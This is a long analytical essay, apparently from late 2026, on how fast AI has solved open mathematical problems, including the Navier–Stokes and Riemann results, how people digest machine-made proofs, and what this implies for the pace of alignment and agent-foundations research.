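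The design has to separate crowding from the growing difficulty of ideas, which are mixed together in historical data. In the speedrun, the problem gets harder with each record. METR estimated that another 1 percent of speed cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour at the point the contest had reached. If a thousand agents started from today's record and made less progress per agent than ten that had started from last year's, nobody could tell whether crowding or the harder problem was responsible. Starting every population from the same program and stopping them all after the same time would remove most of this difference in difficulty. The results would show when additional agents mainly duplicate work or get in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast the ceiling rises, and that rate determines which of Trammell's three cases applies.

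*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also calls for evidence of this kind, since experts disagree wildly about how far AI could accelerate its own development. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* is more pessimistic. It argues that experiments in the next year or two will use AI that cannot yet do all of AI research, so they will show diminishing returns whether or not later systems could sustain an explosion. That is a good reason not to base a forecast on one experiment, but a weaker objection to measuring the ceiling, because tests with successive models would at least show whether the ceiling rises as the agents improve.

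In the paper behind his proposal, Trammell also suggests studying how past improvements to NanoGPT depend on one another. Ten teams could have found ten improvements at the same time if each works without the others, but researchers probably had to find them in order if the later ones help only when the earlier ones are in place. Anyone can test this without new discoveries by removing an old improvement from the program and running it again. Historians can do something similar with a theory by asking which results would still hold without an earlier one, as Turing's do without Church's.

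## How fast AI has solved open mathematical problems

Open mathematical problems are a much larger test of machine research than the NanoGPT speedrun. They have exact statements and long records of human attempts, and since May 2026 AI systems have solved dozens of the best-known ones. A computer can check many of the proofs, so judging them depends less on opinion.

### How long problems used to stay open

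In 2014 AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was posed and when, if ever, it was settled. It updated the list in 2020. Because nobody knows how long the open conjectures will take, Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* uses a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard statistical method that counts an unsolved case for as long as people have observed it. The share of conjectures still open after a given time closely follows an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. On that curve, mathematicians settle about 6 percent of conjectures within ten years, 26 percent within 50 and 45 percent within a century.

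An exponential curve means that a conjecture already open for a century is no more likely to be solved next year than one posed yesterday. If every conjecture needed its own long chain of steps, and mathematicians started on the chain as soon as they heard of the conjecture, hardly any would be solved in the first few decades. The data don't show that delay, but they don't rule out long chains, because mathematicians leave most conjectures alone for years and often solve them with theories built for other purposes. Bergal also warns of biases in the list. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, and unusually hard ones may become more famous.

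In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), Damon Binder used a different list. For every year since 1975, he ranked open problems by how often they appear in the titles and abstracts of papers in zbMATH Open, the main index of the mathematical literature, so a problem's rank can rise and fall. From 1975 to 2025, mathematicians solved about 1 percent of the top 300 problems each year. The AI Impacts curve corresponds to a lower rate, about 0.6 percent a year, probably in part because it covers centuries when there were far fewer mathematicians.

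### Six months of machine solutions

Binder then counted the problems solved since May 2026, by AI alone or by people relying heavily on it.

| Rank | Solved 1975–2025 | Solved since May 2026 | Rise in the yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 96 times |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 39 times |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 57 times |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 47 times |

The 32 solutions in the top 100 are more than mathematicians found from 1992 to 2025. Before 2026, the most in one year was four. Across the top 300, 95 problems were solved in six months, which would have taken about 27 years at the old rate.

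The figure for the ten most-studied problems stands out, but Binder suggests that it may reflect luck or extra effort on famous problems. Luck is a reasonable explanation, because if every problem in the top 300 had the same chance of being solved in those six months, there would be about an 18 percent chance of at least five of the top ten being solved. Outside the top ten, the speed-up doesn't vary much with rank. The AI solutions also resemble human ones. Explicit counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results people found over the previous decade, and disproofs of all kinds make up a third of each.

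These speed-ups measure how many problems AI solves in a year. Running more copies of a model can raise that number without shortening the time it takes to solve any one problem. To judge whether AI has compressed serial work, we need to know how long it spent on each problem.

Part of the sudden rise also came from people asking models to solve certain problems for the first time. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, points out that other models could solve some of the same problems once people knew which ones to try. Two earlier models, for example, then settled whether nonsofic groups exist, a question in abstract algebra, in their ordinary chat interfaces.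 That problem had therefore stayed open for a while even though existing models could solve it. Some of the rise since May may come from clearing a backlog of such problems. If so, the rate will fall once the backlog is gone, unless the models keep improving.

Binder estimates that the computing for a successful solution cost $110 on average. AI companies publish few figures, so the estimate rests on only nine problems, and the amount of computing varied fifty-fold among them. Writing the proof in Lean cost more, about $940 on average over 49 problems. Binder assumes that a human solution takes at least as much effort as an ordinary mathematics paper, which he puts at 0.37 years of full-time research. At a salary of $100,000, that comes to $37,000, more than 300 times the average computing cost. Famous problems have often taken much longer, as with Fermat's Last Theorem, on which Andrew Wiles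 spent seven years.

This comparison leaves out failed attempts by both people and AI. The human failures would include most of the careers spent on the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the problems solved in 2026. The best evidence about AI's failed attempts comes from a single release.

### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer examined the release four days later in *On mass-produced math* (2026) and reported full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 problems (about 234) and solutions in special cases to another 27 percent (about 100).

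| Outcome | Problems | Share of those posed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully solved | 234 | 6 percent |
| Solved in special cases | 100 | 2.5 percent |
| Other progress | 38 | 1 percent |
| No result in the release | 3,628 | 91 percent |

A success rate of 6 percent is very high for open problems. At the human rate for Binder's top 300, people would take about six years to solve 6 percent of a list. But the success rate depends heavily on which problems people choose. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported a rate of 45 percent in an earlier announcement.

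About 42 percent of the results came with a complete formal proof in Lean. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. A formal proof guarantees that the conclusion follows, but someone still has to check that the theorem written in Lean is the one mathematicians were asking about. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, considers this a bigger concern than bugs in Lean itself. He expects people to read the proofs and fix them where necessary, which he says will take time.

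Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result used, on average, as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

If the model spent three hours on every problem, including those it failed to solve, the whole list took 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per result and 51 per full solution. One copy would have needed 500 days, whereas 4,000 copies could have finished in three hours. Parallel work therefore accounts for much of the large number of solutions, but each solution still took only about three hours.

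Three hours of computing is not necessarily three hours on the clock, since the model can follow several lines of thought at once. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that a result took between 1 million and 20 million tokens. Writing 20 million tokens in three hours would require about 1,850 a second, more than twice the 750 that OpenAI offers with GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras's chips. If the high estimate is right, the single agent probably did some of its thinking in parallel.

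The token counts also roughly indicate whether the model thought faster than a person or needed fewer steps. A person talking at 150 words a minute would take between 80 and 1,700 hours to say as many words as the model wrote. Binder's 0.37 years is about 740 working hours, well within that range. Speech is a crude measure of thought, but this evidence suggests that the model did a comparable amount of thinking much faster, and there is no clear sign that it needed fewer steps.

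The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been open since 2002. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard, and so famously difficult, to improve even slightly on the approximate answers that one of the main existing methods gives. Gasarch, who works on computational complexity, expected in 2006 that someone would prove the conjecture by 2011, and in 2016 that someone would prove it by 2026. In January 2026 he thought a proof would take another 10 to 20 years, but it was released nine months later. Since a specialist who had followed the problem for two decades was so far off, forecasts of how long alignment theory will take deserve at least as much doubt.

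### Eighty-eight hours on the equations of fluid motion

A month earlier, OpenAI had used far more computing power on one problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down under these equations, with speeds growing without limit in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

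On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems, and it also tried them on some easier problems. One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out motion. The agents' success with Euler led the company to concentrate on Navier–Stokes.

| Stage | Agents at work | Time |
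|---|---|---|
| Show that an Euler flow can break down without an outside force | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours |
| Solve Navier–Stokes, with the Euler result supplied in the prompt | About 10,000 in the successful group | About 38 hours, if the Euler work began at the launch |
| Write and check the proof in Lean | GPT-6 Astra | 17 hours |

The first two stages add up to the 88 hours from launch to solution. In the second stage, different groups first tried different approaches. OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to gather the most useful findings and put them into new prompts, and the successful group worked from prompts of this kind. OpenAI also replaced the model with a better-trained version during the run. People decided which problem the agents should work on and guided what passed between groups.

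Nearly all of the reasoning happened in parallel. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens in solving Navier–Stokes. At 750 tokens a second, one agent would need five and a half years to write that much. In the run's 88 hours, it could write about 240 million, so the longest chain of reasoning was at most 0.2 percent of the total. That share might be somewhat larger if the internal model ran faster, but it would still be tiny.

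We can't conclude that 10,000 agents shortened the work by five years. Many of them must have followed approaches that failed or repeated one another's work, and nobody has published a second run with 100 or 1,000 agents. A single agent with good judgment might not have needed most of the 130 billion tokens. Binder puts the cost of the solution at $2.7 million, roughly 24,000 times the average for the other problems with data. Such a large search suggests that OpenAI ran so many agents because it didn't know which approach would work, just as the American government tried five methods of producing material for the atomic bomb.

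The agents also started from substantial progress that people had already made. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI relied heavily on a strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa that departed radically from the methods most mathematicians were using. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had taken up the same strategy with the help of several AI models. According to Scientific American, they worked on it for about a year and made slow progress until 15 August, when they proved that Euler flows can break down under an outside force. OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck told reporters that the company's Euler proof used completely different means, but Scientific American notes that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's.

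Buckmaster and Alpöge also influenced the timing. OpenAI started its effort after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and later realised that the rumour was about their work. They had not solved Navier–Stokes, but a mathematician who believes that a solution exists will search longer and with more confidence, and OpenAI was prepared to spend millions of dollars. Buckmaster asked whether the model had learned from drafts he had put into Codex. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI investigated and said that his prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system.

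The 88 hours therefore cover only the last part of the research. They still matter for serial research time, because once the strategy existed, the agents took less than four days to complete a step that might have occupied specialists for years. The figure doesn't show how long the agents would have needed to find the strategy themselves.

### New results built on other new results

Parallel work alone could produce 372 separate solutions. A new result that depends on another new result is better evidence about serial work, because it could not be completed until the other was finished. The October release contains an example in Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers.

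The problem begins with equations such as

y² = x³ − 2

and asks for a method that can decide, for any equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications, whether it has a solution. For solutions in whole numbers, mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such method exists. (The example does have one, x = 3 and y = 5.) The question for solutions in fractions remained open.

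An obvious way to settle it was to carry over the answer for whole numbers. This required an equation in x and some other unknowns that has a solution in fractions exactly when x is a whole number. Adding a copy of this equation for each unknown would turn any question about whole-number solutions into a question about fractions. A method for fractions would then give a method for whole numbers, which is impossible. But nobody could find such an equation. Leech and colleagues explain that the model's 62-page proof works without one.

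The proof relies on two other new results from the same release. One concerns elliptic curves, a family of equations that includes the example above, and the other proves part of a conjecture by Jean-Marc Fontaine and Barry Mazur. Two agents could prove these supporting results at the same time, but the final proof is not complete until both are proved. The three papers are dated 6 and 7 October. In ordinary research, other mathematicians would probably have spent months reading the two supporting papers before anyone built on them.

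Another result in the release, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, was also useful immediately, since four other papers in the release cite OpenAI's paper on it, dated 30 September. The hypothesis restricts where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, which improves estimates of how the prime numbers are distributed. OpenAI did not use its usual procedure for this result, so the work probably took much more than three hours of computing.

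This is the best evidence in the release that AI can compress a chain of research as well as solve many problems at once. However, the chain for Hilbert's problem has only two steps, although each may contain many smaller ones. Who put the steps together is also unclear. OpenAI provided the prompts for only ten of its proofs, so in most cases outsiders can't check whether the model found the supporting results because the proof required them or people gave them to it.

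A longer chain of results would need more reliable steps. Three of the 372 results, a little under 1 percent, were withdrawn in the first four days, before people had read most of the papers. At an error rate of 1 percent, a theory built from a hundred such results, each depending on the one before, would be sound only 37 percent of the time. Formal proofs greatly reduce this risk, except when a definition is badly chosen, and they would let an AI build on its own work without waiting for people to read it.

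### VP ≠ VNP and the invariant subspace problem

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. The conjecture, made by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant in the late 1970s, concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Both combine all the products formed by taking one number from each row and each column. The determinant adds half of these products and subtracts the other half, while the permanent adds them all. The subtraction allows shortcuts for calculating the determinant that don't work for the permanent.

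Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares the two results. A circuit here is a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications, and for a table with n rows, the proofs show that a circuit for the permanent needs at least this many operations, where c is some positive constant in each case:

Anthropic: exp(c (log n)^(4/3))

OpenAI: exp(c (log n)^(5/4))

The first expression equals n raised to the power c(log n)^(1/3). This exponent grows very slowly but without limit, so the number of operations eventually exceeds any fixed power of n, even n¹⁰⁰, which is all the conjecture required. The best known circuits need about 2^n operations, far more than the lower bound from either proof, so nobody yet knows the true minimum.

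Losing either company's work on VP ≠ VNP would have delayed the proof by less than a day, if the delay is measured by the gap between independent discoveries, as with quantum mechanics. But a company can hold a finished proof until a rival publishes, so the release dates may differ considerably from the discovery dates. The different bounds at least suggest that the companies didn't use exactly the same argument.

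On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space must map some smaller part of the space into itself. An operator is a rule that transforms the points of a space, and the smaller part must be a closed subspace containing more than the point zero. The counterexample shows that the answer is no. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal Claude model found the argument, that Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

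The paper is only five pages long, so its argument can't contain a very long chain of new steps. It may still use a lot of earlier theory, and the search for it may have been enormous. Much of the delay in solving this problem probably came from how hard it was to find the right construction among a great many possibilities. AI is well suited to such problems because it can try many constructions at once and discard those that fail.

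### Problems that nobody had stated

People chose and stated the problems in all of these cases. Binder's ranking can include a problem only if mathematicians already have a way to refer to it, and OpenAI gave its model a list. It is clear what would count as an answer to such a problem, and in mathematics an AI can often check whether it has one, so large numbers of attempts are useful. As in the earlier example of majority voting, extra attempts help much less when nobody can recognise the right answer.

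Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, distinguishes two models of progress in mathematics. In what she calls the checklist model, mathematics advances when somebody solves a problem from a list of major ones. Her alternative, the generative encounter model, treats mathematics as open-ended, so its development also depends on what people want from it and experience in doing it. The solutions of 2026 are overwhelming evidence of progress under the checklist model. The generative encounter model matters more for agent foundations, which has no agreed list of problems.

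Even an official problem statement can differ from the question people mainly had in mind. The rules for the Navier–Stokes prize allowed a solution in which an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI gave its agents that version along with the others, and they solved it. Awan notes that the better-known question, whether a fluid left to itself always flows smoothly, is still open. The forced version was a legitimate target, and the difference harms nobody in this case. But if researchers asked an AI to prove that a design was safe, a similar gap between the formal statement and what they meant by "safe" could be disastrous. They would have to find the gap before relying on the proof, and a faster search for proofs wouldn't find it for them.

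The problems that stayed unsolved are harder to interpret. Some of the roughly 3,600 may need only more computing or a slightly better model. The Riemann hypothesis moved from a partial result in October to a full proof in November, so a failure in one month may be weak evidence about the next. Others may need a concept that nobody has yet, in which case giving the same model more time might not help. OpenAI could investigate this by running the same model on a random sample of its failures with ten and then a hundred times the computing. If the share solved rose steadily, too little search would explain much of the failure. If it soon levelled off, missing concepts would become a more likely explanation, though the model's own weaknesses could produce the same pattern.

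How much faster proofs would speed up a theory of alignment depends on how much of the work is proving things. If researchers would spend half of one of Soares's 25-year pieces of work deciding what to prove, it would still take twelve and a half years with instant proofs. To finish it within months, AI would also have to speed up the choice of definitions and questions, which it didn't have to do for any of these results.

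## Whether fast proofs bring new concepts and understanding

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, and no person had read all of it. Computers confirmed within a day that it was correct. Mathematicians therefore knew that the most famous open conjecture in their subject was true before any of them understood why.

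### The Riemann proof

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the prime numbers using what is now called the zeta function. The inputs where this function equals zero determine how far the number of primes up to a given point departs from a smooth estimate. Riemann hypothesized that all these zeros, apart from a well-understood family, have real part 1/2. If he was right, the departures are about as small as they can be.

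Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the problem. He steered Claude toward combining two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and wrote afterwards that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline begins on 6 October, so the final stage of the work took at most six and a half weeks, though it drew on years of preparation. He published the code with only a four-page note. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, his attempts to get readable text out of Claude had produced more than 250,000 pages.

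Eight days earlier Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and prominent advocate of Lean, had posted four questions to ask about any proof of this kind, which Torres (2026) lists in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Does the statement written in Lean mean what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis? Does the code compile? Does it prove that exact statement? Could the proof be passing only because of a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step? The first question was easy to answer because the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted the wording. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four in Alpöge's favour.

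Most of this checking took hours. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 files had compiled by the afternoon of the release, and that an independently written checker checked the entire exported proof in 28 minutes. The check that nobody had secretly redefined a symbol was among the slower ones because it could not run on several processors at once.

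None of this explained the result. Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in *After the heroes*, McBurnett 2026). Maksym Radziwill, a number theorist at New York University, told Quanta Magazine that a proof in code only shows that the symbols follow the rules. In mathematics, as in the rest of science, people ask why, he said, "and this doesn't answer it at all". He also found "nonsensical statements" in Alpöge's four pages.

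Official acceptance will be slow as well. The Chinese news site 科学网, in *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute still lists the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved. The institute's million-dollar prize requires formal publication and at least two years of scrutiny.

### Shorter versions and readable ones

Mathematicians do know the outline of the argument. Naskręcki (2026), in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, divides it into 14 components and links them to the Lean code. The components form three stages:

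1. Take a sum over the primes up to x, adjusted so that it stays small if the primes are regular. Call it G(x). The proof combines several such sums and shows that, for every x in some range from Y to Y^(3/2), with Y as large as one likes and ε as small as one likes,

   G(x) ≤ x^(1/2 + 9ε)

2. A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would push the sum above this limit somewhere in such a range. So there is no zero to the right of the line.
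3. The zeta function has a mirror symmetry, by which any zero to the left of the line would have a partner on the right. So every zero is on the line.

Specialists understand the second and third stages well. Almost all the difficulty is in the first, which uses a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For the primes up to x, the chain has about √x lifts, or roughly a thousand when x is a million.

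The readable accounts are weakest at this stage. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, wrote the 265-page guide *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) with help from three AI systems. Its 22 November draft reduces the main inequality to 13 numbered hypotheses and proves none of them outright. He has since added a 45-page outline of a shorter version of the proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account, which identifies the steps it accepts without verification.

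Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic produced the shorter version, again with Claude. On 25 November they posted the same theorems in two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. The comparison of the versions assumes that a specialist reads ten pages a working day, with 50 lines of Lean per page.

| Version | Length | Reading time | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
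| Original Lean proof | 17 million lines | 136 years | Nothing |
| Claude's written version, unpublished | 250,000 pages | 100 years | Unknown |
| Sernau's readable edition | 300,000 lines | 2.4 years | Nothing |
| Rubinstein's guide | 265 pages | 5 weeks | Proofs of 13 hypotheses |
| Adriazola's account | 73 pages | 1½ weeks | Some steps taken on trust |

In five days, people and AI cut the time needed to read a complete proof from more than a lifetime to less than three years. Most of the original length was padding, so it is a poor measure of the argument's depth. The shortened proof is still formidable. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and few people know all of that. Mathematicians have begun learning it anyway. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes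 how hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, speak about the proof.

### Masullo's manuscript

On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page manuscript that Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, had written without AI. It aimed to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a broader statement that Alpöge's code also covers. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had been reading the manuscript for months, and the plan had been to polish it for another year before announcing anything.

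Readers using AI models reported problems with Masullo's manuscript within hours. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that by 25 November Masullo himself considered it far from ready. A public project of about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the manuscript into Lean. McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the argument rests on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The manuscript therefore does not prove the hypothesis at present, though parts of it may be useful.

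The project reached this verdict within ten days. Before that, after months of expert reading, Vakil had described the manuscript as "so far looking good". Ninety people could help because each could test a different passage. Finding a false statement is easier to divide among many people than learning a new way of thinking, which every reader has to do individually.

### Tao's five stages

Digestion means turning a first proof into an explanation that people understand and can build on. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an essay based on a lecture at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians, places digestion in a sequence. Somebody finds a proof, somebody verifies it, and somebody writes it up clearly. Other mathematicians then accept the result and use it in their own research. Finally, the result enters the textbooks in its natural generality, "given its right proof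 rather than its first proof". Tao calls this last stage canonicalization and considers it the slowest and most valuable.

AI has greatly accelerated the first two stages. Unless the remaining stages keep up, Tao expects "proof indigestion", in which correct proofs pile up faster than anyone can explain, referee or absorb them. The Riemann proof fits this description closely, though Tao gave the lecture months before the proof appeared.

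A much older case shows what digesting a proof can add. Niels Henrik Abel proved in 1824 that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained which equations have such formulas by studying the symmetries among their solutions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that Abel's original proof is now essentially forgotten, while Galois's framework transformed algebra. If mathematicians had stopped at Abel's proof, they would have had the answer without the framework that made it useful elsewhere.

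Tao also warns that a proof can be too smoothly written. Human authors leave signs of struggle, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, that show readers where to slow down. Tao learned how the mathematician Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through difficult papers. AI-written proofs tend to explain trivial steps at length and new ones too briefly.

Tao gives two kinds of reason for thinking that digestion will stay slow. The first is that acceptance is something a community of people does, so authors and their software cannot do it for them. This is true almost by definition, but it matters only where somebody needs the community's acceptance. The second is that AI explains proofs badly, and Tao himself expects that to improve considerably. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT go further, and imagine AI agents that distil a vast library of machine-made mathematics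 into a form that suits human readers. (Etingof consults part-time for Anthropic.)

### Whether the next result has to wait

Waiting for people to digest each step would seriously slow the development of a long theory. Suppose a theory consists of ten results, each depending on the one before. An AI proves each result in a week, and people take six months to digest it.

| Arrangement | Time until the tenth proof | Time until people have digested everything |
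|---|---|---|
| AI waits for people after every result | 4.7 years | 5.2 years |
| AI continues, and people digest the results in order | 10 weeks | 5 years |
| AI continues, and ten groups each digest one result as it appears | 10 weeks | 8 months |

The last row holds only if a group can understand the tenth result without having absorbed the other nine. That is unlikely in a theory built on new concepts, so people also have to work through the results in sequence. But the AI doesn't have to wait for them unless the choice of the next step depends on a person's understanding.

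So far, follow-up results have often come quickly. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem in OpenAI's October release used two other results from the same week. Within ten days of Alpöge's announcement, the company Axiom had extended his method to further families of number systems, assuming that three published theorems are correct. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that in November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted a claimed proof that a fluid can break down without any outside force. That would be a stronger result than OpenAI's September proof, which needed such a force.

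People can sometimes keep pace too, especially with counterexamples. Alpöge disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, in July 2026. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) cites Tao's "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample", which was published on 21 July, at most three weeks after the disproof.

In an October update to *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's papers could do all sorts of new things with them. He took this as a reason to keep human understanding central, "unless, of course, you're happy to outsource" the understanding and the applications to AI as well. After the Riemann proof, he expected distilling its ideas to take years.

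For most theorems, people who outsource the proof lose insight and enjoyment, but the results are still sound. The stakes are higher when people have to act on a theorem. To rely on a proof that some AI design is safe, they would have to understand its definitions and final statement, which could be a few pages instead of thousands. They would not have to understand every step, since Lean can check the steps. In the Riemann proof, the definitions and final statement had been in Mathlib for some time, and nobody disputed what they meant.

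### Definitions and the theorem economy

David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, thinks his profession has long rewarded the wrong part of the work. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), he describes the theorem he considers his second best. Once he had the right definitions, he knew it was true and could see that proving it would be straightforward. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding a framework in which it was easy to state.

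He never submitted that paper to a journal. He used one of its definitions in another paper to settle a classical conjecture, which made his reputation. Others eventually included the definitions in a 700-page book. He says that under his profession's unwritten rules, definitions earn no credit and the best jobs go to whoever proves the hardest theorems.

If Bessis is right about where the difficulty lies, a count of solved problems overstates how much of mathematics AI has accelerated. But his example is one mathematician's experience, and he admits that research isn't always like that. The equations of fluid motion were defined well over a century before anyone could show that a flow breaks down.

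*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) makes a related criticism of Tao's sequence. The five stages describe what happens to a piece of mathematics after somebody has made a claim, but not where the claim came from or why anyone thought it worth making. A new concept usually enters before the claim is made, though it can also enter during digestion, as Galois's did.

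### Ideas that came from AI

The nearest thing to an AI-made concept that others have adopted is probably a method. In May an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number could grow only barely faster than n. Aaronson (2026) explains that the model used advanced results from algebraic number theory to find arrangements with about

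n^(1 + ε) pairs, where ε is roughly 10⁻³⁸

That was enough to refute the conjecture, though the gain is very small. The model had found a new use for existing concepts. Shortly afterwards, the human mathematician Will Sawin improved the construction to about n^1.014. He evidently understood the idea well enough to make it much stronger, so people can learn from an AI's argument and extend it.

The Riemann proof may contain something more original. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting how long the chain of theta lifts should be, which he thought would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". But he had chosen the general approach himself, and he says the argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. Axiom's extension shows that the method works beyond its first use. Mathematicians have only just begun to digest the proof, and whether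 number theorists adopt the chain as a tool depends on that work. The proof almost certainly contains new links between branches of mathematics, but nobody knows where they are, which Pagel calls the extraction problem.

On 25 November the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a candidate quantum theory of gravity, which he had developed over several months with GPT-6 Astra. A candidate theory is closer to what agent foundations needs than a solved conjecture is, because no list of problems specifies what the theory should look like. Chandrasekaran's theory is too new for anyone to have adopted it.

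Experts disagree about how original this work is. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof could be mathematics' "Move 37", a move the program AlphaGo played in a 2016 Go match that experts first thought was a mistake but that later changed how people thought about the game. The Stanford Daily's *'Like space aliens landing'* reports that speakers at a 2026 Stanford symposium roughly agreed that defining the right concepts remains a human task. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July and is on leave to work for Google DeepMind, expects AI to propose insightful definitions within a few years.

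None of these cases involves a definition from an AI that mathematicians have taken into general use. That is only weak evidence that AI can't produce one, because the wave of machine solutions is just seven months old and Bessis's definitions needed years to reach a textbook. Companies have also mostly asked their models to solve stated problems, which gives the models little occasion to invent new mathematical language. Alpöge does draw a lesson about concepts from the proof, saying that any real difficulty indicates that "our setup is just dumb at the moment".

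### AI in agent foundations

Agent foundations depends on definitions more than most of mathematics does, and it has no accepted account even of what an agent is. In March 2026, someone posted a question on a forum for alignment researchers that began *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*. A researcher who works with David Lorell on this kind of theory gave a discouraging answer.

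Lorell tried to hand a task to a language model about once a day. The models were most useful as an improved search engine, finding a known fact relevant to the problem. Occasionally they completed a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple, and they had begun to speed up the team's programming dramatically. For anything novel they were "almost always useless", producing sentences that sounded relevant but made no sense.

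Later in the thread, someone who had hardly tested Fable and Sol, the newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI, said they had noticed no significant difference and asked whether the models had changed this. The team replied that it was too early to tell, but that the new models were definitely better at what their predecessors already did fairly well. Stronger models have appeared since, and a few researchers' impressions are weak evidence about a whole field. Still, these impressions match the pattern in mathematics, where AI is much better at proving statements than at deciding what to state.

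In a small example of more productive use, an October 2026 project mentored by the AI researcher Richard Ngo studied people who sabotage themselves, treating a person's present and future selves as players in a game. It defined new kinds of equilibrium by varying a standard test of whether a player could gain by changing a single move. AI helped substantially with the mathematics, and the joint work produced definitions and results about agency, though other researchers have yet to build on it. That month, a team at Arcadia Impact, a British AI safety organisation, also tried a system for automating its alignment experiments. The system did not make the researchers faster, but it did reveal ways in which automated research goes wrong.

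The hardest part to automate is judging a definition. Lean would accept the proof that leads Demski and Garrabrant's agent to take five dollars instead of ten, because every step is valid. The mistake is using a valid implication to define what would happen, and only someone who already knows that the agent should take the ten dollars can see that mistake.

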